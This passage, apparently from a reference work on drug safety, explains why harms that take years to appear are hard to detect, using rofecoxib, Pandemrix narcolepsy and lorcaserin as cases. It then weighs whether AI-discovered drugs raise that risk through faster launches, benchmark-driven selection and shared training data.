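Reporting a side effect depends on somebody suspecting the drug. A woman who develops a tumour at 60 is unlikely to mention a pill she stopped taking at 50, and her doctor is unlikely to ask. Even if one of them makes the connection, the assessors' usual checks, such as whether the problem goes away when the patient stops the drug, are of little use because she stopped taking it ten years before the tumour developed.

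The invented pill from earlier in this reference, which two million women take, shows how badly the statistics can mislead. It raises the yearly rate of a disease from 20 to 25 cases per 10,000, so 5,000 users develop the disease each year, 1,000 of them because of the pill. Suppose doctors report only one case in 1,000, since they have no reason to blame the pill. That makes five reports, among 10,000 reports about the pill in total. If the same disease accounts for 500 of the 500,000 reports about other drugs, the reporting odds ratio is

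(5 ÷ 9,995) ÷ (500 ÷ 499,500) ≈ 0.5

No analyst would investigate a ratio of 0.5, even though the pill is injuring 1,000 women a year.

The database also doesn't show how many people took the drug, so twenty reports of liver failure could come from 10,000 users or from ten million. The reports don't give the true number of injuries either. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions. Analysts can't correct for this with a single multiplier, because the unreported share depends heavily on how unusual the injury is and whether the drug has been in the news.

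### Counting the people who took the drug

Health records can supply the missing count of people who used the drug. If an insurer's files show who collected a prescription and who later went to hospital, researchers can compare hospital admission rates between users and similar people who took something else. This comparison doesn't depend on a doctor suspecting the drug.

The FDA created its Sentinel system for this purpose in 2008, and by 2016 it contained data on 178 million members of health plans. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same FDA-supplied program on them, and send the FDA summary results. Patadia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Europe had run several projects of this kind but had no lasting system. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began building one, DARWIN EU, in 2022. It uses records from general practices, hospitals and disease registries in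 many countries, and the records' owners convert them to a common format.

A registry follows people who have a particular disease or have taken a particular product. It can collect details that ordinary records leave out, such as what a patient's mother took during pregnancy, and it can keep contacting people for decades. But a registry of patients can't show how common a harm is among exposed people unless researchers link it to other data. Herbst's registry of clear-cell cancers, for example, could describe the cases but could not by itself show what share of DES daughters would develop the cancer. A registry of users does count the people exposed, but it often has no comparison group, and participants drop out over time.

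Records and registries do not remove confounding the way a randomised trial does. The FDA can require a company to run studies after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new products the agency approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one required study. Few of these required studies are large randomised trials, which are slow and expensive.

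The main weakness of insurance records for detecting slow harms is that people leave their insurer. Americans often switch when they change jobs, and most switch again at 65, when they become eligible for Medicare. If one member in five left each year, about 11% (0.8¹⁰) would remain after ten years. Of 100,000 people who started a drug, the insurer could then follow fewer than 11,000 long enough to see a cancer with a ten-year latency. The people who stay may also differ from those who leave, for example because serious illness can make people lose their jobs and therefore their insurance.

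People who leave can also distort the results at their next insurer, which may have no record that they took the drug. Researchers would then count them as non-users. Suppose 30% of the people counted as non-users of the invented pill are former users who still carry the extra risk. The rate in the comparison group is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 25 = 21.5 per 10,000, and the hazard ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.16. By the formula used earlier, researchers would need about 1,400 cases instead of 630 to detect the extra risk.

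Records are likely to be even less complete for an anti-ageing pill. Insurers rarely pay for such products, so healthy users would mostly buy them with their own money, and those purchases would not appear in insurance data.

### Rofecoxib

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), mainly for arthritis, from 1999 until September 2004, when the company withdrew it because it caused heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it by then. The case is a useful test of monitoring because heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, and a doctor who saw one would not usually blame a painkiller.

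Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of a randomised trial, APPROVe. The trial tested whether taking the drug for three years would stop bowel growths from returning in people who had had them removed, so its participants were taking it for prevention. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, reported 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 people on the drug, and 26 among 1,299 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), and there were about 72 extra events per 10,000 person-years. By comparison, the combined hormone pill in the WHI was associated with nine extra breast cancers per 10,000 person-years.

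Spontaneous reports did not reveal even this much larger excess in time. Patadia and colleagues re-examined VigiBase using EB05, which, like the reporting odds ratio, compares observed with expected reports. It also pulls results based on few reports towards 1 and uses the lower end of the confidence interval. Rofecoxib crossed their threshold of 2 for heart attacks only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. By 2006 its EB05 had reached 48. Of the 2,422 reports of heart attacks, 93% concerned attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. Patadia and colleagues suggest that publicity and lawsuits prompted many of these reports.

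This analysis may make the delay look worse than it was, because its listed search terms include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", which many doctors would have written. Still, a different search seems unlikely to change the main finding that most reports came in after the harm was public knowledge.

Patadia and colleagues then looked for the same signal in seven European health databases covering about 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the rate of heart attacks was 4.5 times as high during rofecoxib use as at other times (2.84 to 6.72), which would have been a strong signal four years before the withdrawal. But the method did not correct for confounding, and the ratio later settled at around 2, close to the trial's result, so some of the early figure was probably bias, perhaps because doctors first gave the new drug to older and sicker patients.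 Bias this large will also cause false alarms about safe drugs.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied this problem more carefully, using British general practice records. They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months before (1.18, 1.08 to 1.29). When they repeated the analysis using only the data available at each point in time, the increase became statistically significant after the drug had been on the market for three years.

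A second method, the case-crossover design, gave a significant result after only two years. It compares each patient's drug use just before the heart attack with their use in earlier months, so fixed characteristics such as genes or long-standing habits cancel out. However, everyone in the analysis had started rofecoxib before the heart attack, and some of the earlier months fell before the first prescription. This inflates the apparent link between the drug and heart attacks, so the three-year figure is probably more reliable. The design is also of little use for slow harms because it relies on the injury occurring soon after the patient takes the drug.

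*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) reduced confounding more simply, by comparing rofecoxib with celecoxib, a similar painkiller that doctors gave to similar patients. It used records from the health provider Kaiser Permanente in California. The odds of a serious heart event were 59% higher on rofecoxib than on celecoxib (1.59, 1.10 to 2.32), and more than three times as high on large doses. The data ended in December 2001, so a routine monitoring system could in principle have produced the result well before 2004.

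Better monitoring might not have led to faster action, though, because a randomised trial had already suggested a risk. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on the older painkiller naproxen. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The Kaiser data did not support this, since naproxen users had slightly more heart trouble than people who had stopped taking such painkillers (1.14, 1.00 to 1.30). Researchers who later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials found that the evidence of harm was statistically significant by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. The FDA added a warning to the label in April 2002, but sales continued.

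It is doubtful that rofecoxib's harm was slow to emerge. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months, and many people concluded that short-term use was safe. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the hazard ratio changed little over time and that the data were consistent with an early increase in risk. With so few events, a trial can take 18 months to reveal a risk that was there from the start. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clear increase only after three months of continuous use.

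One estimate is that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. It comes from multiplying the trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 people by 80 million users. This is probably far too high, because the trial's participants were meant to take the drug for three years, while many ordinary users took it for a few weeks. Even a tenth of that number would be unacceptable for a painkiller with several alternatives.

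### Narcolepsy after the Pandemrix vaccine

In the autumn of 2009, Finland began vaccinating its population against pandemic influenza with Pandemrix, which contained an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response). Healthy children and young people were among the priority groups. A few months later, doctors began seeing children who could not stay awake because they had narcolepsy, a lifelong sleep disorder that often comes with cataplexy (sudden loss of muscle control).

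*Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* reports that the rate of narcolepsy in Finns under 17 rose from 0.31 per 100,000 a year between 2002 and 2009 to 5.3 in 2010. Narcolepsy was not on the list of possible side effects that the EMA had given countries to watch for, but specialists noticed the increase, much as doctors in Boston had noticed the clear-cell cancers.

Finland could then check the suspicion against its whole population. Every resident has a lifelong identity code that links vaccination records to hospital diagnoses. Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, studied all 915,854 children born between 1991 and 2005, 75% of whom had received the vaccine. The main analysis included 46 cases in vaccinated children and seven in unvaccinated ones. The rates were 9.0 and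 0.7 per 100,000 person-years, a ratio of 12.7 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). This amounted to about one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated children, or roughly 43 in all.

The main worry about this result was that parents who had heard the vaccine might cause narcolepsy would be quicker to take a sleepy vaccinated child to a doctor. The researchers therefore ended their main analysis on 15 August 2010, the day before the story reached the media. They also dated each case from the first time a nurse or doctor recorded the sleepiness, because diagnosis often came much later. After the news broke, the average wait between referral and diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42.

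Studies in other countries confirmed the link. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines*, an overview of earlier reviews, gives a pooled relative risk in children of 14.3 when researchers counted from the first symptoms and 5.0 when they counted from diagnosis. The size of the risk is uncertain, but even the lower figure is hard to explain by publicity alone.

Early studies can also underestimate a harm when diagnosis is slow. English researchers first estimated the extra risk of narcolepsy at 1.9 cases per 100,000 doses. Eight years after the vaccine came into use, Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, raised the estimate by about 50%, to 2.9 per 100,000, because some affected children were diagnosed only after the first study ended. Over the eight years after vaccination, they found extra risk only for symptoms that began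 in the first year. But only five vaccinated children became ill between years four and eight, so they could have missed a modest late effect.

Monitoring worked about as well here as anyone could reasonably expect, but its warning came too late for most of the injured children. Finnish clinics gave nearly all the vaccine doses for people under 20 in the last nine weeks of 2009. In February 2010, one of the researchers first wondered whether a case of narcolepsy was linked to the influenza virus itself. If a product reaches a whole population in two months and its harm takes a few months to appear, almost everyone will receive the product before the first warning.

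The harm was also easy to spot because narcolepsy is so rare in children. Suppose the vaccine had caused 43 extra cases of a disease that 60 in every 100,000 children develop each year. Among the 688,566 vaccinated children, doctors would have expected about 413 cases in a year and seen about 456. The number could vary by about 40 in either direction by chance, so probably nobody would have noticed. If the extra cases had been spread over twenty years, researchers might not have found them even with Finland's excellent records.

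### Lorcaserin

When the FDA approved the weight-loss drug lorcaserin (sold as Belviq) in 2012, it required the manufacturer, Eisai, to run a randomised trial to test whether the drug harmed the heart. Researchers gave lorcaserin or a placebo to 12,000 overweight or obese people who had either heart disease or diabetes with other risk factors, and followed them for a median of three years and three months.

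Lorcaserin passed the test the trial was designed for, with a hazard ratio for serious heart events of 1.005 (95% confidence interval 0.842 to 1.198), well below the limit of 1.4. But the FDA (2020) reported that 462 people on lorcaserin (7.7%) developed cancer, compared with 423 (7.1%) on placebo. That was one extra cancer for every 470 people treated for a year. Cancer rates did not differ between the groups in the first months, but the gap grew with time on the drug.

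The difference is small enough to be chance. If the two groups were equal in size, the relative risk was about 1.09, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.25. By the formula used earlier, a trial would need about 4,000 cancer patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of that size, and this one had 885. The excess also involved several unrelated kinds of cancer, including pancreatic, colorectal and lung. That could mean the drug speeds the growth of many tumours, but a chance difference would look the same. According to *Obesity, diabetes, and cancer*, the trial originally reported no imbalance in cancers, and the difference was found when the FDA reviewed the data.

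Other evidence made the result more worrying. *Unraveling the serotonin saga* reports that rats on very high doses had developed abnormal masses in breast and brain tissue. An increase that grows with time on the drug is also what one would expect if the drug caused cancer. FDA said in a January 2020 alert, *Safety clinical trial shows possible increased risk of cancer with weight-loss medicine*, that it could not yet conclude that lorcaserin contributed to the risk. A month later it asked Eisai to withdraw the drug, and Eisai agreed.

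Withdrawing lorcaserin early seems to have been the right decision. The drug produced only modest weight loss and did not reduce heart attacks, so even a fairly uncertain cancer risk could outweigh its benefit. The same risk may be acceptable in sicker patients, and researchers are now testing the drug in Dravet syndrome, a severe form of childhood epilepsy. The drawback of the early withdrawal is that we may never know whether lorcaserin causes cancer.

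Of the three products, lorcaserin is the closest example of a slow harm involving a common disease, and neither reports nor health records would have been likely to expose the harm. Overweight people already have a higher risk of several cancers, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. In health records, differences between people who take weight-loss drugs and those who don't could easily produce or hide a 9% increase. The trial could detect the imbalance because it assigned the drug at random and about 96% of participants completed the study. Even so, the trial, which was meant to study something else, revealed the problem more than seven years after approval, and it could not have detected a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

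### How often do problems emerge, and how late?

These three products are famous partly because something went wrong, so they say little about how common such problems are. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, looked at all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and followed them until February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and the FDA's public safety announcements:

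| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Products with at least one new safety problem | 71 of 222 (32%) |
| Withdrawals | 3 |
| New boxed warnings | 61 |
| Safety announcements | 59 |
| Median time from approval to the first problem | 4.2 years |
| Middle half of those times | 2.5 to 6.0 years |

Safety problems were more common among psychiatric drugs, biological products and drugs that received accelerated approval, which the FDA often grants based on a surrogate endpoint. Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of safety problems as other drugs (rate ratio 2.20, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21).

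The 4.2 years measures the time until the FDA acted, which depends on when people started using the drug, how quickly somebody noticed the harm and how long the agency took to respond. It should not be read as the typical latency of a drug's harms. The study also could not count harms that nobody has found. Its median follow-up was 11.7 years, so it could have recorded no safety problem for a drug like DES. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study that followed drugs for longer and found that half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction.

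The FDA seems to have become somewhat faster at acting on safety problems. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 560 products approved up to 2019 and examined whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers had made a difference. Among products with a safety problem in their first five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The share of products with such a problem also fell, from 20.7% to 14.4%. That drop could be due to chance, and if it is real, it could mean either that drugs were safer or that harms were missed. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the drugs, the overall time to a first action had not changed significantly. Because the comparison covers only five years, it can't show whether the FDA has become better at finding slow harms.

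### What AI adds to monitoring

Much of the information about side effects is in free text, such as doctors' notes, hospital letters and patients' posts online. People are too slow to read this text in bulk, but language models are well suited to the work. *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 that used language models to analyse drug side effects, 33 of them for monitoring after approval.

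Most of the 49 monitoring studies tested whether a model could find drugs and side effects mentioned in a text, tell whether the writer linked them, and translate everyday descriptions into standard medical terms. Only six went on to look for side effects that appeared unusually often with a drug, which is the step that can reveal a new harm. Some models performed very well, but few researchers had tested them on data from other sources. A model that reads one hospital's notes accurately may do worse with another hospital's abbreviations.

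Even accurate models can produce many false alarms when the harm they are used to detect is rare. Suppose a model reads a million notes, of which 1,000 describe a real drug injury. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 900 notes correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so fewer than one in 50 flags will be right. Newer models should make fewer errors, and they can do a first check of the notes they flag, so this problem will probably shrink.

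Missing information is harder to fix. Chhikara and Hammad (2025), in *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment*, warn that AI trained on incomplete records may miss real signals, raise false ones, and make a drug look safe in groups who rarely see a doctor. Their example is a severe skin reaction linked to a gene variant that is more common in East Asian patients, which a system trained mostly on records from other populations could overlook. Both work for drug companies, and their article is an opinion piece with no new data, but the argument is sound and applies especially to slow harms. If a woman's current insurer has no record of the pill she took fifteen years ago, no model can find it in that insurer's data. A language model that searches notes for doctors' suspicions will find nothing if the doctor never suspected the drug.

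Searching structured records for patterns is more promising, because it can find a link that no doctor has made. The two studies that looked back for rofecoxib's heart risk suggest that such a search could have found it years earlier. But the researchers knew which drug and which disease to examine. A search for unknown harms would have to check every drug against every disease. With 1,000 drugs and 1,000 diseases, that is a million pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 25,000 harmless pairs would look harmful by chance. A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms, but it also hides small increases in common diseases, which are already the hardest slow harms to detect.

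AI could still save many people from harms that appear quickly. In the formula for harm already caused, *U* × (*L* + *D*) × *r*, better monitoring can reduce only *D*, the time it takes to detect the harm once cases appear. It can't shorten the latency, *L*, so it can prevent at most a share *D* ÷ (*L* + *D*) of the injuries. For rofecoxib, *L* was a few months at most and *D* was about five years, so in principle nearly all of the harm was avoidable. For DES, *L* was about 20 of the 25 years, so perfect monitoring could have prevented only about a fifth of the harm.

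AI might get around latency only by finding an early sign of a slow harm, such as a change in a blood test years before the disease appears. Many DES daughters had abnormal vaginal tissue long before any of them developed cancer, and a doctor who examined them as girls could have seen it. But doctors don't examine healthy girls for that without a reason, so the girls' records would have contained no sign of it for an AI to find.

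## Does it matter for slow harms that AI found the treatment?

AI could make the problem of slow harms worse, though it didn't create it, since AI played no part in the discovery of DES or hormone therapy. The argument that it will rests on four claims: AI-discovered drugs will arrive faster and in greater numbers, doctors will have little experience of drugs like them, developers will have chosen them for high scores on tests that leave out slow harms, and many of them will depend on the same data. There is some truth in each claim, but nobody can yet check any of them against real slow harms, because no AI-discovered drug has been in use long enough to reveal one.

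### More drugs, sooner

AI has shortened the first stage of drug development. Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn’t delivered* reports that Insilico took an average of 12 to 18 months to bring each of 22 drug programmes from discovery to the safety studies that precede human trials. AI-discovered and AI-assisted compounds are also entering trials at an increasing rate, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) surveyed the pipelines of over 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

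Patients have not yet received new drugs any sooner as a result. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that total development times across the industry grew in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade. The computational scientist Peter Coveney told Scientific Computing World that AI might in some cases cut total development time from ten years to nine.

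If new drugs do arrive faster, the harm from any one drug stays the same, because the formula for harm already caused, *U* × (*L* + *D*) × *r*, doesn't depend on how quickly a company found the drug. But more drugs will be on sale before their slow harms are known. If companies launch two preventive drugs for healthy people each year, and a slow harm takes ten years to detect, 20 such drugs will be on sale before anyone knows whether the first is safe. At six launches a year, there will be 60. If one in 20 has a slow harm, that means three harmful drugs instead of one.

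Tripling the number of drugs may not triple the number of injuries, though, because only so many healthy people are willing to take a preventive pill. If the same users are spread across three times as many drugs, the total number injured stays about the same. But each drug then has a third as many users, so researchers need three times as long to collect enough cases to detect its harm. They needed about 630 cases for the hypothetical pill described earlier.

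### Unfamiliar targets and structures

Doctors can best anticipate a drug's slow harms when people have already taken similar drugs for decades. Zasocitinib has a small advantage here because people have been taking Sotyktu, which acts on the same target, since 2022. Rentosertib has no such predecessor in lung fibrosis.

Most AI-discovered drugs are more like zasocitinib. Roland found that the largest share of AI programmes used the software to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and that fewer used it to find the target. An earlier analysis, BCG's *AI Drug Discovery*, suggests that AI companies preferred well-understood biology to prove that their technology worked. If so, they may move into less-understood biology as they gain confidence. The analysis also lists possible first-in-class drugs for three less familiar targets, SHP2, WRN and MALT1.

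The molecules are also often similar to known ones. *AI-Designed Molecules in Drug Discovery, Structural Novelty Evaluation, and Implications* (2025) examined 71 published cases using the Tanimoto coefficient, which divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the total number found in either. Two molecules with 50 features each, 30 of them shared, score 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Similarity to the closest known relative was above 0.4 in 58.1% of cases where the software was trained on molecules already known to work, but in only 17.9% of cases where it used the structure of the target protein. Preliminary results in Freilich and Rai's *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs* show that the average AI-generated drug was no more novel than comparable drugs.

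Unfamiliarity is a good reason to worry about a particular drug, but not about AI-discovered drugs in general. Many drugs discovered without AI have also been unfamiliar, including DES, the first synthetic oestrogen.

### How software predicts toxicity

Developers use toxicity prediction partly to make up for missing experience. They start with molecules whose effects scientists have measured, and write each one as a line of text that records its atoms and bonds. They then convert the text into a list of structural features, or into a network in which the atoms are points and the bonds are lines. According to *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026), many developers train a model twice. The first round uses a very large set of molecules to teach the model general chemistry. The second uses a smaller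 set with toxicity labels, such as "toxic to the liver" or "not toxic to the liver". Given a new molecule, the finished model typically produces a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of toxicity.

The best-known labels come from Tox21, a US government testing programme. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used in a 2015 competition. It had 12,060 training compounds and 12 laboratory tests, each checking whether a compound affected a particular receptor or stress response. About a third of the labels were missing because nobody had run every test on every compound. Competitors had to predict the results for 647 other compounds.

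The 2015 winner scored 0.846, which means it would rank an active compound above an inactive one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ebner and colleagues tested seven other methods on the same compounds, and none beat it. They concluded it was unclear whether toxicity prediction had improved much in ten years.

A score of 0.846 is good enough to help chemists decide which compounds to make first, but not to replace testing. *ToxReason* (2026), another benchmark for toxicity models, warns against treating a model's output as standalone evidence in clinical or regulatory decisions. Coveney objects that nobody can currently say how reliable such predictions are for new inputs. If he is right, the predictions are least trustworthy for unfamiliar molecules, where they are needed most.

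Two of the 12 Tox21 tests measure activity at the oestrogen receptor, so a model trained on them would very probably flag DES. But doctors already knew that DES acted like an oestrogen and prescribed it for that reason, so the prediction, though correct, would not have warned anyone about the harm to their patients' daughters.

### Why slow harms are missing from the labels

These are some of the labels that developers commonly use:

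| Label | What counts as a positive result | How long the effect takes to appear |
|---|---|---|
| hERG | The compound blocks a channel that helps control heart rhythm | Minutes |
| Tox21 | It affects a receptor or stress response in cells | About a day |
| Ames | It causes mutations in bacteria | Two or three days |
| LD50 | The dose that kills half the test animals | Days |
| ClinTox | The drug failed in human trials because of toxicity | Weeks to a few years |
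| Carcinogenicity | It causes tumours, usually in rodents | Up to two years |

The model *ToxLens* (2026) uses the first four. The rodent cancer studies come closest to measuring slow harm, but they produce many false alarms. Regulators are also asking for fewer of these studies, so developers will have fewer new results to train models on.

Some toxicity labels do draw on long human experience. *CoTox* (2025) used UniTox, a collection built by having a language model read 2,418 FDA drug labels and rate each drug for harm to different organs. A drug label can list a slow harm, but only after somebody has discovered it. People had taken the combined hormone pill for more than 20 years before the WHI trial showed that it raised the risk of breast cancer. Until then, a collection like UniTox would have given developers no reason to suspect this risk.

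Labelling a harmful drug "safe" is worse than leaving it unlabelled, because the wrong label trains the model to predict that similar molecules are safe too. Nobody can tell which drugs now labelled safe have slow harms that researchers haven't found.

Many slow harms also can't be captured by a single label on a molecule. In the WHI trials, the same oestrogens raised the risk of breast cancer when women took them with a progestin and lowered it when women took them alone, so a single label for whether they cause breast cancer would have been wrong for one of the two groups. DES caused a rare cancer in the daughters of the women who took it. A useful label would have to record the dose, the length of treatment, the other drugs taken and whether the harm fell on the user or her child. There are far too few known slow harms to fill in a table of such labels.

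### Choosing the top scorer

Leaving a harm out of the score is not always dangerous. It depends on whether the harm tends to come with a high score.

Suppose a developer scores candidates on potency, absorption and short-term toxicity. One candidate in 100 causes cancer after ten years, but the score does not measure cancer risk. If that risk is unrelated to the score, the top scorer has a 1% chance of causing cancer, the same as a candidate picked at random, no matter how many candidates the developer compares.

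Now suppose that whatever causes the cancer also improves the score. Perhaps the harmful molecules stay in the body longer, which makes a once-daily pill possible but also damages tissue over many years. Scores follow a bell curve, and harmful candidates score one standard deviation higher on average (about one harmless candidate in six scores that far above the harmless average). At a score *t* standard deviations above the harmless average, harmful candidates are overrepresented by a factor of e^(*t* − ½). At *t* = 4 that factor is about 33, so for every 99 harmless candidates there are 33 harmful ones, and the chance of harm is 33 ÷ 132, or 25%. The more candidates the developer compares, the higher the top score tends to be:

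| Candidates compared | Chance that the top scorer causes the cancer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 49% |

Picking the highest-scoring candidate can also lower the risk. If harmful candidates score one standard deviation lower on average than harmless ones, the best of 10,000 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the cancer. Something like this probably happens with drugs that cause cancer by damaging DNA, since the Ames test catches many of them within days.

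The property that earns a drug a high score can also cause harm, as probably happened with rofecoxib, which was developed without AI. Merck's chemists designed it to block an enzyme called COX-2 while sparing a related one, COX-1, because blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach. That selectivity made rofecoxib look better than older painkillers in the short term, but it is also the leading explanation for the heart attacks the drug caused.

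AI makes very large searches practical. The bioengineer James Collins and his team at MIT generated millions of candidate antibiotics by computer and made 24 of them, seven of which killed bacteria selectively. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a search that covered more than 11 billion possible compounds while fully examining fewer than one in a thousand. But drug companies were using robots to test hundreds of thousands of compounds long before this. In the table, going from 10,000 candidates to a million only doubles the risk. AI would therefore make this problem moderately worse, and only where higher-scoring candidates are also more likely to cause the harm. Nobody has measured how often that is the case.

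In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make people much better at reaching goals they can measure easily, and that other goals will fall behind. Trial and error works when results come back quickly, but it teaches little about consequences that take decades to appear.

In the mathematical model in Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a system pursues only some of the things people care about, and all of those things compete for limited resources. Under fairly broad conditions, the system eventually drives the neglected ones as low as they can go. It isn't obvious that drugs involve the same competition, since a molecule may not have to give up safety in year ten to be gentle on the liver in week two. The result is a warning about drugs only where there is such a trade-off,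 as there seems to have been with rofecoxib.

### Shared data and shared mistakes

At least one documented data problem has spread from one project to others. After the 2015 competition, other groups copied the Tox21 data into larger collections and changed it. Ebner and colleagues found that in one widely used collection, the Therapeutics Data Commons, missing labels became zeros, and the marks showing which ones were missing seem to have disappeared. A compound that nobody had tested therefore looked the same as one that had tested negative. Careful developers can correct this if they know about it, but many published results are based on altered versions of the data.

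Suppose ten anti-ageing drugs each have a 5% chance of causing a slow harm. If the risks are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one drug is harmful and almost no chance that all ten are. If all ten come from models with exactly the same blind spot, there is a 5% chance that every drug is harmful and a 95% chance that none is. The expected number of harmful drugs is 0.5 in both cases. But with a shared blind spot, any harm would affect all ten drugs at once, and users could not reduce their risk by switching to a rival product.

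However, a shared harm would be easier to discover, because researchers could combine cases from all ten drugs, and a warning about one would lead them to check the rest. To share a harm, the drugs would also have to be alike in whatever way causes it, and two molecules from the same software can be very different. Large drug companies train models partly on their own private test results, which should make their blind spots less uniform. The industry also had shared blind spots before AI, since nearly every company ran the same standard tests. The data error is known to recur, but a recurring slow harm is still only an inference.

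### The case against treating AI origin as a risk

A drug's effects depend on its structure, not on whether a chemist or a computer proposed it.

The example of the top scorer supports this view, because a candidate's chance of causing cancer in that example depends only on its score. A molecule that a chemist found by chance would carry the same risk as one with the same score that a developer found by searching through a million. So a regulator who knows a drug's target, structure, scores and trial results should learn very little more from hearing that AI found it. In practice, regulators don't know everything, such as which properties the developer selected for most strongly. An AI origin may then be a useful hint, but it is better to ask about those things directly.

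AI-discovered drugs must pass the same trials as any other drug, as their defenders also point out. This is a good answer to the concern that AI lets companies skip safety testing, but a weaker one on slow harms, because the trials are too short to detect them in any drug.

### What the success rates show

The most hopeful argument is that AI removes more toxic compounds than older methods did, and early trials give it some support. Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded. With so few drugs, the true phase 1 rate could be from about 68% to 97%, and the phase 2 rate from about 12% to 74%.

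Later figures are less striking. Roland puts the phase 1 success rate at 75% for AI-enabled drugs from small companies over the latest three years, still well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. But the phase 2 rate was no different, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare. AI's apparent advantage also depends on the benchmark. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes an FDA estimate that about 70% of all drugs get through phase 1, which would leave AI with hardly any advantage. For phase 2, however, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives an industry average of 29%, so four out of ten looks rather good.

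It's also uncertain how much of the phase 1 advantage comes from AI. Jayatunga's team included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and researchers usually already know a lot about the safety of old drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived drugs rely on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies supplied much of the data and used "AI-discovered" in different ways.

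"Success" in phase 1 usually means that the company went on to phase 2, which is not the same as the drug being safe. The AI-designed drug DSP-1181 seemed safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. There have also been serious safety failures. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, the company whose software helped design zasocitinib, stopped work on another drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

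Even if AI does make drugs safer in the short term, this says little about year ten. Suppose 5% of the drugs entering phase 1 have a slow harm. If these drugs pass as often as the others, which is likely when the harm takes a decade to appear, then 5% of the drugs that pass will have it too. Now suppose drugs with slow harms are also somewhat more toxic in the short term, so that 75% of them pass compared with 88% of the rest. The share among drugs that pass is then

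(0.05 × 0.75) ÷ (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.88) ≈ 4.3%

So passing the trial lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.3%. Better toxicity screening could have a similarly small benefit, which would still matter. But a high phase 1 success rate offers little reassurance to a healthy person deciding whether to take a pill for 30 years.

### How long a direct test would take

Researchers could try to settle the question by comparing the slow harms of AI-discovered drugs with those of other drugs, but that would take years. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, the first ordinary patients will reach ten years of use in 2037. By then the software that helped design it will be at least 15 years old, and its record may be of little use in judging drugs designed with newer tools.

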